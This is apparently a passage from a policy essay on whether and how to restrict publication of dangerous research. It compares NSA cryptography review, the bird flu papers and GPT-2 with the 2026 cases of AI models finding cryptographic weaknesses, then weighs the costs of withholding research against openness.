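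By August 1989 the voluntary arrangement was not enough to settle disputes. MDWiki's *George Davida* cites a *New York Times* report from that month about a paper on codes that was sent out despite US objections. Davida told the newspaper that the NSA had "bullied the academic community". The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) listed the NSA's review of material for open meetings among the causes of conflict between academic and government cryptographers.

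### What carries over to AI research

**Public funding** gave the American government most of its influence in both fields. NIH money connected it even to Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands. A rule tied to public funding for AI would reach many university researchers but miss companies such as OpenAI and Google, which pay for their own research. The 2026 biology policy suggests a partial substitute. It encourages laboratories without federal money to follow equivalent procedures, and failing to do so may affect their eligibility for government contracts as well as grants. AI companies that sell to the government would have reason to take a similar warning seriously.

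Private ownership also affects whether a reviewer sees the work before it is published. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish in leading journals, so editors read their papers before the public did. An AI company can put a paper or a model on its own website without asking any editor.

But a company that owns a model can keep the weights and let people use the model through an online service, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. The virologists had no such option, because health officials looking for dangerous mutations had to know what the mutations were. When the danger of AI research lies in a method described in a paper, the company faces the same problem as the virologists. It needs a trusted way to share the details, and experts may work them out anyway if the method is familiar.

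Review in both cases was weakened by its **national reach**. An American board had to advise on a Dutch paper that mattered most to countries where the virus was spreading. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* records the chair's statement that the board did not want the United States to dominate a global issue. The WHO could at least bring the affected countries together and build on its existing agreement on sharing viruses. A national reviewer for AI would have even less control, because anyone with enough computing power can train a model without samples from abroad. In 2019, for example, a student in Munich copied GPT-2 while OpenAI, in San Francisco, was still withholding it.

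The **speed** of review may be the hardest feature to transfer to AI. The new biology board has 90 days to assess a proposal, while the researchers behind Grover built their fake news generator in about two months. Writing the rules takes even longer. The government released its 2024 policy 14 months after the board made its recommendations, then allowed another year before it took effect. A reviewer of AI research could work faster by reading papers at the same time as the journals, as the cryptographers did, but would then run the risk that worried the NSA.

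It would also have far more to read. In 2025, NeurIPS alone received more than 200 times as many submissions as the number of papers cryptographers published in a year around 1982. Biology reviewers could at first use a list of 15 pathogens and toxins to narrow down what they had to review, but AI has no comparable list.

Reviewing projects before they begin would transfer more easily to AI. The biosecurity board concluded in 2012 that the finished manuscript was a poor stage at which to discover a problem, and participants in the 2019 AI exercise said much the same. A company could ask about possible misuse before training a model, and it would not need a government grant or a journal to do so.

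The cryptographers' appeal committee is also worth copying, but with different members. The NSA had expert knowledge, but it also had an interest in reading other people's messages, and it appointed two of the five people who would hear complaints against it. AI companies face a similar difficulty when they consult the NSA, which made requests of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 about the companies' cryptographic findings. A rival AI company would also have the technical knowledge, but it would have a commercial reason to delay a competitor's work.

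Davida's warning about compulsion is relevant to any voluntary scheme for AI. The 1981 arrangement in cryptography faded without becoming compulsory. In biology, the government gave advice in 2011 that two journals were free to ignore, and in 2026 it banned federal funding. The first voluntary review did not cause that change alone, since accidents at government laboratories and the argument over the origins of COVID-19 contributed to it. Researchers who agree to optional review still have reason to ask what the reviewer could later require of them.

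## The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026: two laboratories, outside experts and a government agency

In 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography that human experts had missed. Anthropic followed coordinated disclosure for its first major discoveries, as security researchers customarily do when they find a flaw in somebody else's software. This worked well in July for a code that nobody was using yet, but it was much harder to apply to the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December, which affect cryptography already in use across the internet.

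### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers usually call the person who discovers a flaw the finder and the organisation that can repair it the vendor. The normal sequence is:

1. The finder sends the vendor a private report with enough detail to reproduce the problem.
2. The finder sets a date for going public, or the two sides agree on one. Google's Project Zero allows 90 days, and many other researchers do the same.
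3. The vendor writes a repair and sends it to customers.
4. The finder and the vendor announce the flaw, often on the same day. The finder may keep the technical details back for a few more weeks so that people have time to install the repair.

If the deadline passes without a repair, the finder normally publishes the flaw anyway. Publication puts users at risk for a while, but a vendor that could wait indefinitely would have little reason to hurry, and users who know about a flaw can at least stop using the product. Finders sometimes extend the deadline when a repair is nearly ready. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the deadline may be only a few days. Since 2025, Project Zero has also named the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw.

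No central authority runs this system, though governments encourage it. On 15 July 2026, for example, the NSA published joint guidance on setting up a disclosure programme to work with security researchers.

Coordination gets harder as more organisations need to know about a flaw. Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in the processors of most of the world's computers. Project Zero told the chip companies Intel, AMD and ARM about them in June 2017. Fixing them also required changes to operating systems, browsers and cloud services, so companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Amazon had to know too. They all planned to stay silent until 9 January 2018, more than seven months after the first report.

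Programmers were changing the Linux operating system in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing through an unusual change that would slow computers down. The Register reported a serious processor flaw on 2 January, and the companies went public the next day, six days earlier than planned. Some smaller cloud providers and operating-system projects had received no warning, and neither had the US government's computer emergency team. Intel later told Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws.

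### HAWK, July 2026

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for checking that a message or website is authentic. Its designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature schemes if they become powerful enough. In July 2026 HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards.

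The HAWK scheme had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find a weakness. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* (2026) reports that the finding reduced the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack.

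Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June, four to eight weeks before publishing it on 28 July. It asked academics whether its findings were valid and sent advance copies to the US government and industry partners. The news also went out on NIST's public mailing list on the day of publication. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day because a repaired version would have been too large or too slow to compete.

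The custom of coordinated disclosure determined who heard first, and the competition provided an obvious place for the public notice. Anthropic decided the rest itself, including whether to publish the full method with demonstration code. It could publish this much because HAWK did not yet protect anybody's data. The designers needed advance notice to check the result and decide what to do, but they had no customers waiting for a repair.

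The result was also easy to check. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, a post on a cryptography blog, explains that someone who finds an attack that runs in a few hours can send out the code for others to try. Anthropic's other main result that month concerned a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the model was right. False alarms waste recipients' time, so a laboratory whose models produce many plausible results has to do a lot of checking before it warns anybody.

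In its announcement of 28 July, Anthropic named several other algorithms it had studied and gave a rough size for each improvement, but left most of the details for later. It also asked what researchers should do if a model discovered a weakness with an immediate effect on real systems. Anthropic thought the answer would need input from universities, governments and industry.

### Published and withheld findings

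By December, Anthropic had published one set of discoveries, about lattice cryptography, and was withholding another. OpenAI was also withholding findings of its own. The two sets are easy to confuse because news of both came out within a week.

| | Lattice results | Withheld findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic, using unreleased Claude models | Anthropic and OpenAI separately, while testing unreleased models |
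| Cryptography affected | The mathematics behind two new standards designed to withstand quantum computers | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet now |
| Present danger | None in practice | No immediate threat to the public, according to the companies |
| Who heard in advance | Outside cryptographers and the US government | The US government |
| What the public received | Papers and proofs | A warning and advice to upgrade |

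Confusing the lattice results with the withheld findings could lead to a bad decision. A bank deciding whether to adopt the new standards, for example, might be tempted to wait because the lattice results slightly reduced Anthropic's long-term confidence in the mathematics behind those standards. But the withheld findings are a reason to move sooner, because they are weaknesses in the older cryptography the bank would be replacing.

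### Rumours and the lattice papers

Lattice cryptography protects data using mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on it. Anthropic privately shared its findings with several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat, CIRG Says*. Anthropic also gave drafts to the US government.

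The subject stayed out of the news for about ten days. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI laboratories were almost certainly withholding cryptographic "bombshells", and predicted that some AI discoveries would break systems in use. The journal *Nature* ran a speculative story the next day. On 27 November Aaronson described a coming breakthrough that would not endanger systems in use, but the speculation continued. Zvi Mowshowitz, who published a detailed timeline in his newsletter, thinks much of the early alarm came from people misinterpreting Aaronson.

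Some people who knew about the work then gave hints. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on the main paper, posted a cryptographic hash of its title. The Partnership on AI had once considered hashes as a way for authors to delay publishing a paper without losing credit for it. Guessing the full text of a paper is practically impossible, but a title is short enough for a computer to test many possibilities until one produces the same hash. Hoskinson had not added random text to the title, the usual protection against this, and somebody had recovered the title by 7:10 the next morning.

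On the same Sunday, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group. The post led to more speculation about a breakthrough, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Weis then said that the group was independent of Anthropic and that his post was not an announcement.

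Anthropic published four papers at about 6 p.m. on 30 November. It said the main result, a theoretical attack using a quantum computer, had no practical consequences for today's security systems. The other three papers increased the company's confidence in a slower alternative kind of lattice cryptography.

Some readers were angry that they had worried for nothing. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received an advance copy, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". He had publicly reassured cryptocurrency owners before the release and, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), asked why that had been left to "random folks like me". Elliot Glazer, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the main paper had not needed responsible disclosure and called the secrecy shameful.

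Glazer's criticism is easier to make after the experts have finished checking. A company that finds a new attack on an important standard has good reason to get a second opinion before saying publicly that the attack is harmless. Kobeissi's complaint is stronger, because his own posts showed that somebody could calm people without revealing the result. Anthropic could have released a similar statement several days earlier. But it was also withholding more serious weaknesses. Saying that all deployed cryptography was safe would have been misleading, and reassuring people only about the lattice paper might have led reporters to ask what else the company had found.

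### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

The review group, CIRG, appeared over the weekend of 28 and 29 November. It had 21 members from institutions including MIT and Stanford. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) traces many of them to a mid-November workshop on lattices at MIT. Researchers in the field learned of the finding after the workshop. NPR does not name a founder, and the group seems to have formed among colleagues who already knew each other.

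Anthropic had shown its findings to several of the group's members in advance, so the group was able to publish an assessment on the same evening as the papers. The group agreed that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards in use, since applying it to them would take at least 10³⁰¹ quantum operations. It also thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack.

CIRG advised organisations to continue adopting the new standards, since waiting would only prolong their reliance on older systems that a quantum computer could break more easily. It recommended designing systems whose algorithms can be replaced quickly, and asked NIST to standardise a wider variety of methods. It also urged AI laboratories to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had put into each. A failed attack by a powerful model is some evidence that a system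 is strong, but only if other people know how much effort went into the attack.

The group had no authority over Anthropic and could not delay the papers, change them or demand to see other findings. Nobody had to follow its advice. Its influence came from its members' reputations and from Anthropic's announcement, which linked to the group's assessment.

CIRG shows that a shared panel of experts can work quickly. It published 14 days after Anthropic first shared the findings, while the dispute over the bird flu papers took months. But CIRG's task was much easier. It assessed how dangerous a result was after Anthropic itself had decided to publish, whereas the biosecurity board had to advise on whether to publish, and its members disagreed about what the research would enable. It also helped CIRG that the field was small and its leading experts had just attended the same workshop.

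The group was not entirely independent. Anthropic picked the first outside readers and decided which findings they would see, much as OpenAI chose the experts who explained its physics proof. But CIRG published under its own name, and its members could damage their reputations by endorsing a bad analysis. Its published assessment covers only the lattice papers, so it does not check the findings that the companies withheld.

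### The government and the withheld findings

Private talks about the more serious discoveries had begun in the summer. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

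*The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research. The agency wanted only small, tightly defined teams to continue the work, in close coordination with it, according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which summarises an article from the German news site Heise. The *Financial Times* linked the request, which the NSA had made before the rumours began, to a discovery separate from Anthropic's lattice paper.

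#### The notices of 2 December

The government made the discoveries public on 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected. The NSA published an advisory with recommended steps for organisations. In a separate joint statement, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the statement did not identify the affected systems. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but wanted government and industry to upgrade faster because criminals and foreign adversaries would eventually have similar AI.

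Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid. His statement is useful confirmation from outside the companies and the US government, but the public cannot check it the way they could check the HAWK attack.

Several major technology companies supported the government's advice that evening. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used older standard. The companies withholding the findings have not said whether P-256 is affected. But outsiders can look for clues in such changes, as they did with Linux in 2018. The advice also narrows their search, because it indicates which cryptography people should stop using.

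#### The joint statement of 5 December

OpenAI and Anthropic then issued a joint statement. In the text on OpenAI's website, they say that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

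The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Without those dates, outsiders cannot calculate how long the companies have kept the weaknesses secret or when an ordinary 90-day deadline would have passed.

The statement does not mention the reported request for a pause. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took a sentence about the futility of slowing research as appearing to confirm that testing continues. In the full statement, the companies attribute that argument to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. They also write in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic abilities, which is consistent with both AFP's reading and testing by the small teams the NSA wanted. VandeHei wrote on 6 December that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

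It is also unclear how freely the companies could have refused. The NSA made a request, and the companies describe "close consultation" with the government about what to disclose and when. But VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A company that needs the government's goodwill for its next model might treat a request almost as an order. Cryptographers who sent their papers to the NSA under the voluntary scheme of 1981 at least had published steps to follow and a committee to appeal to.

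### How much to disclose

Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work in cryptography, argued in an essay that week for careful disclosure without slowing research. She wrote that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic also argued against slowing research in their statement, adding that early discovery gives defenders time. Both companies found weaknesses separately, which supports this argument, since a pause at either one would not have stopped the other. Their separate findings do not show how soon a less advanced laboratory would succeed.

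The NSA has not publicly explained why it wants a pause, but VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress. Goldwasser's argument does not fully address this fear. Even if rivals will eventually find the same weaknesses, stealing the work could save them months or years, and they cannot steal research that nobody has done. But during a pause, the companies might miss other weaknesses that defenders need to know about. Restricting the work to small teams would be a compromise, and Goldwasser and the agency may disagree less about that than about a complete stop.

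Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised the communications on 2 December. He wanted the companies to publish, or at least to name the affected algorithms and the size of the effect. Anthropic had done roughly this in July, when it listed algorithms it had made progress against before releasing the details. With the same information about the December findings, engineers could prioritise the systems most at risk, and researchers could stop building new products on the affected algorithms.

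Naming an algorithm also tells attackers where to look, which matters more now that a model can do much of the searching. Mythos needed only about 60 hours and $100,000 to find the weakness in HAWK, and an attacker who knew which algorithm to study could avoid spending that much on many others. But attackers were already likely to study the most widely used algorithms, so the value of secrecy depends on how surprising the affected algorithm is. Outsiders cannot judge that without knowing its name.

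Mallory Knodel, a writer on internet policy, worried more about the rumours than about the mathematics. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) argued that journalists and policymakers should turn to independent cryptographers and standards bodies, and trust established disclosure practice. She praised CIRG and regretted that people had taken its existence as evidence of a catastrophe. She thought everybody should have waited patiently for Anthropic's announcement.

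Knodel's advice fits the lattice papers well. Anthropic consulted experts for two weeks before publishing, and the experts found no practical danger. But she wrote on 3 December, two days before the joint statement, and established practice is a less complete guide to the findings in that statement. Coordinated disclosure relies on a vendor that can issue a fix, but nobody can fix a weakness in the mathematics itself. The owners of the affected systems have to replace the cryptography, often in many separate products.

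That takes far longer than 90 days. If the companies had counted from the day of their joint statement, the deadline would be 5 March 2027, possibly before they had finished moving their own systems. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that US federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange encryption keys, and until the end of 2031 to replace those systems' digital signatures. The remaining systems have until 2035. Publishing the methods in March could therefore expose many organisations that were following the government's timetable.

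If the companies waited for every organisation to finish, they could keep the methods secret indefinitely, because some organisations will always be late, and the slowest would have less reason to hurry. The companies could instead publish a date for reconsidering the decision, or promise to release the methods once certain critical systems had moved. Their joint statement contains neither a date nor a condition.

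A few hours before Anthropic released the lattice papers, two Democratic members of Congress, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, asked for a classified briefing from the companies and government officials. Bill Wright, head of government affairs at the technology company Everpure, told MeriTalk that their request pointed to a broader need for a formal, government-wide process for evaluating, disclosing and responding to cryptographic weaknesses found with AI.

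## What restriction costs open research

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic withheld their cryptographic methods, which kept them from criminals but also from academic cryptographers who might have found mistakes, related weaknesses or better replacements. Withholding research has drawbacks like these whether a laboratory follows its own rule or a shared one. How large they are depends partly on how much the field was already sharing.

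### How open AI research is now

Coakley and colleagues found that between 2014 and 2024, the share of empirical conference papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, while the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%.

Developers of the most capable models have become less open. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers 95 notable models from 2025, which the research group Epoch AI selected by hand. Companies built 87 of them without a university partner, and universities built one on their own. Developers kept the training code private for 80 models and made it open source for four, whereas in 2020 the two numbers were about the same. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest systems.

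*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed the indicators, added companies such as xAI, and collected the information themselves for six companies. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. According to Stanford University (2025), Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 late.

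A company can release a model's weights and still explain little about how it made the model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all offered their main models for download, but their average score was only 30.

Many AI companies publish no research. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports a July 2026 study in which John Ioannidis and colleagues at Stanford found that 166 of 317 AI companies valued at more than $1 billion had never led a research paper. Together, the 317 companies led about 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide in 2025. A few companies' research still attracts a lot of attention. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of AI papers with industry funding had fallen slightly since 2020, while other researchers' engagement with these papers had grown.

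These studies do not record why companies withhold information, and much of the secrecy is probably commercial. A safety rule that held back a few papers a year would barely change their figures. It could still matter a lot in subjects that only a few companies can study, because universities could not easily replace the missing results.

### Results that outsiders cannot check

A reader who doubts a published result can try to reproduce it, which is harder without the code. In an earlier study that Coakley and colleagues cite, researchers reproduced six of seven papers that came with code and data (86%), but only five of 15 that came with data alone (33%). Coakley and colleagues used these rates to estimate how much of the field's work others could reproduce. In 2024, 64% of empirical papers had both code and data, and another 27% had open data only:

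0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

The same calculation gives 28% for 2014. These estimates are rough because the calculation counts every paper with private data as not reproducible and uses rates from only 22 papers.

Researchers can sometimes reproduce a paper's results without its code. One researcher did so for 63.4% of 255 papers by writing the programs from scratch. Even when code is released, others may not be able to run it. Another team could run the code for only 48.3% of 601 computer science papers that supplied it.

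Rewriting a program is much less practical when the original needed a large company's computers. Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many test results for their models but often give too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

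Ioannidis has warned about this kind of secrecy before. He criticised Theranos, a blood-testing company once valued at $9 billion, for making claims that no published research supported, and the company turned out to be a fraud.

Some results are easy to check without full disclosure. A company can give a computer-checked proof to a few experts, or let them test a model on their own questions. Other people must then trust those experts, but that is better than relying on the company alone.

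### Slower work on defences

Publishing dangerous research can also help people protect themselves. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out how to judge whether a publication would help attackers or defenders more.

How much publication helps attackers depends mainly on whether they would have found the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. Defenders might also have made the discovery on their own. If not, the value of publication to them depends on how many people will work on a fix, whether an effective fix exists, and how easily it can reach everyone at risk.

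#### A browser and a lock

Shevlane and Dafoe discuss two kinds of flaw that have opposite results when published: an ordinary software flaw, such as one in a web browser, and a weakness in the locks of large buildings where one master key opens every door. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out the master key from a single ordinary key.

The figures below are invented. "Exposure" is the number of criminal groups that know about the flaw multiplied by the number of unprotected targets.

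| | Browser flaw | Master-key flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups able to use it | 100 | 100 |
| Groups that would find it alone | 40 | 5 |
| Targets at risk | 10,000 users | 10,000 buildings |
| Targets still unprotected after publication and repairs | 500 | 9,800 |
| Exposure if the finder stays silent | 40 × 10,000 = 400,000 | 5 × 10,000 = 50,000 |
| Exposure after publication and repairs | 100 × 500 = 50,000 | 100 × 9,800 = 980,000 |

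Publishing the browser flaw cuts exposure to one eighth, because the maker can send nearly everyone an automatic update. Publishing the master-key flaw increases exposure almost twentyfold. The researcher who found it knew of no simple and complete fix except giving up master keys, and owners would have to change their locks building by building.

In this simple model, publication reduces exposure if the share of targets still unprotected afterwards is smaller than the share of attackers who would have known anyway. These shares are 5% and 40% for the browser, so publication reduces exposure, but 98% and 5% for the locks, so publication increases it. The model leaves out the time before the browser update is ready, when all 100 groups could attack all 10,000 users. Coordinated disclosure avoids most of that danger.

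#### Where AI research fits

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often harder to fix than a software flaw, because it tends to exploit people's habits. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up.

Software might detect a fake voice, but somebody would have to monitor calls, pay for the computing power and deal with false alarms. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector. The Grover team found that after its detector filtered out some fake articles, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many new examples.

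Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not measure that fraction, and AI research varies widely. For example, when an AI program finds software flaws, programmers can often repair them. The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 can also be repaired, but more slowly, because the existing replacements will take years to install. The case for publishing the methods should become stronger as more systems switch to the replacements.

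Publication may be the right choice even when it helps attackers more than defenders, because it can also bring benefits such as scientific progress and economic growth. Shevlane and Dafoe left out these benefits and considered only deliberate misuse.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common reason for publishing, that another group will soon release the same work. If every group reasons this way, they all publish. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

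### Exclusion of poorer researchers

Withholding code and weights does the most harm to researchers who cannot afford to build their own. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "compute divide" between institutions with large computers and those without. Researchers at poorer universities, especially in the Global South, often depend on older models or restricted free versions. Open methods have helped groups such as Masakhane, a grassroots network that builds tools for African languages.

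Openness alone cannot remove this divide. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* that adapting a large model to a particular subject can require expensive processors, even when anyone can download the model. Still, a university that can afford to adapt a model may lack the money to train one, so downloadable weights let it do work that would otherwise be impossible.

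Unequal access can also influence which subjects the field studies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing and adjusting models before release. To study problems that appear after release, outside researchers would need data on how people use the models, and the companies hold most of it. Wan and colleagues found that use and its effects were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

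### Concentration of power

If a few companies keep the best methods and models to themselves, they may gain too much influence over how society uses AI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, saying that if everyone had AI, no small group could have "AI superpower".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that the effects of openness vary over time and are mostly beneficial in the short run. Code and ideas cost almost nothing to copy, so releasing them lets more people use existing technology.

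In the medium term, when companies have time to invest in new research, the effect of openness on progress depends on whether they choose it or are pushed into it. A laboratory that chooses to publish more probably speeds up progress, at least in basic research. If a law or custom pushed every company to publish, they might earn less from their discoveries and spend less on making them, but they would also waste less effort repeating one another's work. Bostrom could not say which effect would be larger.

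Bostrom's main long-term concern was a race to build AI far more capable than people. Suppose the leading laboratory needs six months to make a finished system safe. If it is a year ahead of its rivals, it can do the work and still be first. If its rivals have the same code and are only two months behind, it will lose its lead by waiting. Openness can therefore discourage the laboratory that most needs to be cautious from taking the time to make its system safe.

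Bostrom also doubted that openness would always spread power. If everyone had the same algorithms, success would depend more on computing power and data, which could favour the already rich and powerful. But if only one clever idea were missing, openness would give small groups a better chance.

He still favoured openness about safety methods, risks, goals and plans, as long as it did not reveal too much about how to build the system. He thought outsiders could be especially useful in safety work, because developers can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities.

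A laboratory could also publish freely now and stop when the technology becomes dangerous. Bostrom argued that if a laboratory can stop sharing whenever it likes, its present openness is not a reliable promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Researchers would also disagree about when to stop. Those who think AI already speeds up its own development would say the time has come, while others would continue to publish for years.

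### Discouragement of harmless work

A rule meant for dangerous research may also discourage people from starting safe projects. This effect is hard to measure because there is no record of projects that nobody started.

Bostrom noted that AI researchers like to publish partly to show their skill to future employers, and that this probably matters most to talented young researchers. A doctoral student choosing between two equally interesting subjects has good reason to avoid the one where a reviewer might delay the thesis. This risk could steer students away from computer security, where harmless and even protective research often has to describe attacks.

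A review can also flag a lot of harmless work. At the ACL language-processing conferences in 2024, reviewers flagged almost 100 papers for every one that the ethics committee recommended rejecting, though most of the flagged papers avoided a full review because the ethics chairs did a quick first check.

Some discouragement is intentional. If a student drops a plan for a voice-cloning tool and builds a detector instead, the rule may have done some good. Research is lost when the student avoids the whole subject because they cannot tell which projects the rule covers.

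### Reducing the costs without full release

A laboratory can avoid some of these drawbacks without releasing everything to everyone. The laboratory with the video-synthesis model has four main options, which it can combine.

#### Access for vetted researchers

The laboratory could give the model's weights to researchers who build detectors and to outside experts who want to check its results. This would preserve much of the benefit for defence.

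Giving the weights only to approved applicants would not help all researchers equally. A well-known professor can prove her identity and purpose more easily than an independent researcher or somebody at a little-known university, and a university without powerful computers might be unable to run the model. If the laboratory decides who gets access, it can exclude its critics or offer too little access for useful work, as OpenAI did with the Grover team in 2019. Each extra copy of the weights also increases the chance of a leak.

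#### Redaction

The laboratory could publish a paper about the model without the code, weights or most sensitive steps. Other researchers would learn what is possible and could discuss its effects.

Shevlane and Dafoe explain that each part of a publication helps different people. A new scientific insight is most useful to experts who could almost have found it themselves, while a model's weights help people who cannot pay to train one. A laboratory that withheld only the weights would hinder a poor criminal more than a government with its own computers, but it would also hinder a small university more than a rich company.

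Redaction makes results harder to check, and experts may work out the missing steps anyway, as some participants at the 2012 bird flu meeting warned.

#### Delayed publication

If a laboratory publishes everything after six months, outsiders can eventually check the work, build on it and use it for defence, but they can do none of this during the delay. Even a short delay may hurt a student whose next job depends on the paper, although publishing a cryptographic hash of the paper in the meantime could help protect her claim to the discovery.

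Six months might be more than enough to repair the browser flaw. It would help less against convincing fake video, and the laboratory may then keep extending the delay unless it has committed to a date or condition for release.

#### Public notice

A laboratory that withholds research could also announce that it is doing so. A useful notice would give the general subject, the reason, the date of the decision and the date the laboratory will reconsider it. Outsiders could then prepare for the danger and count how often each laboratory withholds research. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested that laboratories coordinate how they communicate these decisions, to avoid public confusion and mistrust.

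A notice that work has been withheld does not let anyone check or use the research, and naming the subject can help attackers as well as defenders, as with the cryptographic findings. The public also cannot tell whether safety is the real reason unless an independent reviewer sees the withheld work and is allowed to say publicly whether the explanation is true.

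## Shared standard or separate rules: the arguments tested on the cases

In most of the cases so far, someone who held the work or wanted to publish it also made the final decision on its release. The table shows who controlled each part of the review, how long it delayed release and who could bypass it.

| Case | Criteria | Procedure | Decision | Delay gained | Who could bypass the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
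| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | About four to seven months | Anyone able to train a copy |
| NeurIPS, since 2020 | The conference | The conference | Program chairs | None outside the conference | Authors who post the work elsewhere |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | The company | The company | The company | Six months for some papers | Other laboratories with the same idea |
| Cryptography papers, from 1981 | The NSA, with no public test | A study group's voluntary scheme | Authors and journals | Almost none | Any author or journal |
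| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | A US advisory board | The board, the government and the WHO, largely improvised | Two journals | Several months | The authors and the journals |
| US biology funding, 2026 | The government | The government | The funding agency | About 90 days, before the work starts | Laboratories without federal money |
| HAWK, July 2026 | Anthropic, guided by custom | Coordinated disclosure | Anthropic | Four to eight weeks | Anyone who found the same weakness |
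| Internet cryptography, December 2026 | None published | Two companies, consulting the US government | The two companies, as far as outsiders know | Not known | Other laboratories with capable models |

None of these rules covered everyone who could have released the work. Where the length of the delay is known, it was weeks or months.

The delay was more useful in some cases than in others. A few weeks were enough for HAWK, which nobody was using yet, but replacing today's internet cryptography will take years. Google DeepMind's six-month delay mainly protected its products.

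The cases also differ in how many groups had the same result. Several groups copied GPT-2, two teams made bird flu able to spread through the air, and two companies found weaknesses in internet cryptography. A shared standard helps most in cases like these, because an organisation achieves little by withholding work if another publishes it.

### The case for a shared standard

The argument for a shared standard has five premises, and the cases support some of them much better than others.

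1. **Some AI research would do more harm than good if its authors published all of it.** GPT-2 is weak evidence for this, since OpenAI found no strong signs of misuse. The weaknesses of December 2026 are better evidence, although the public has to take the word of the companies and officials who have seen them.
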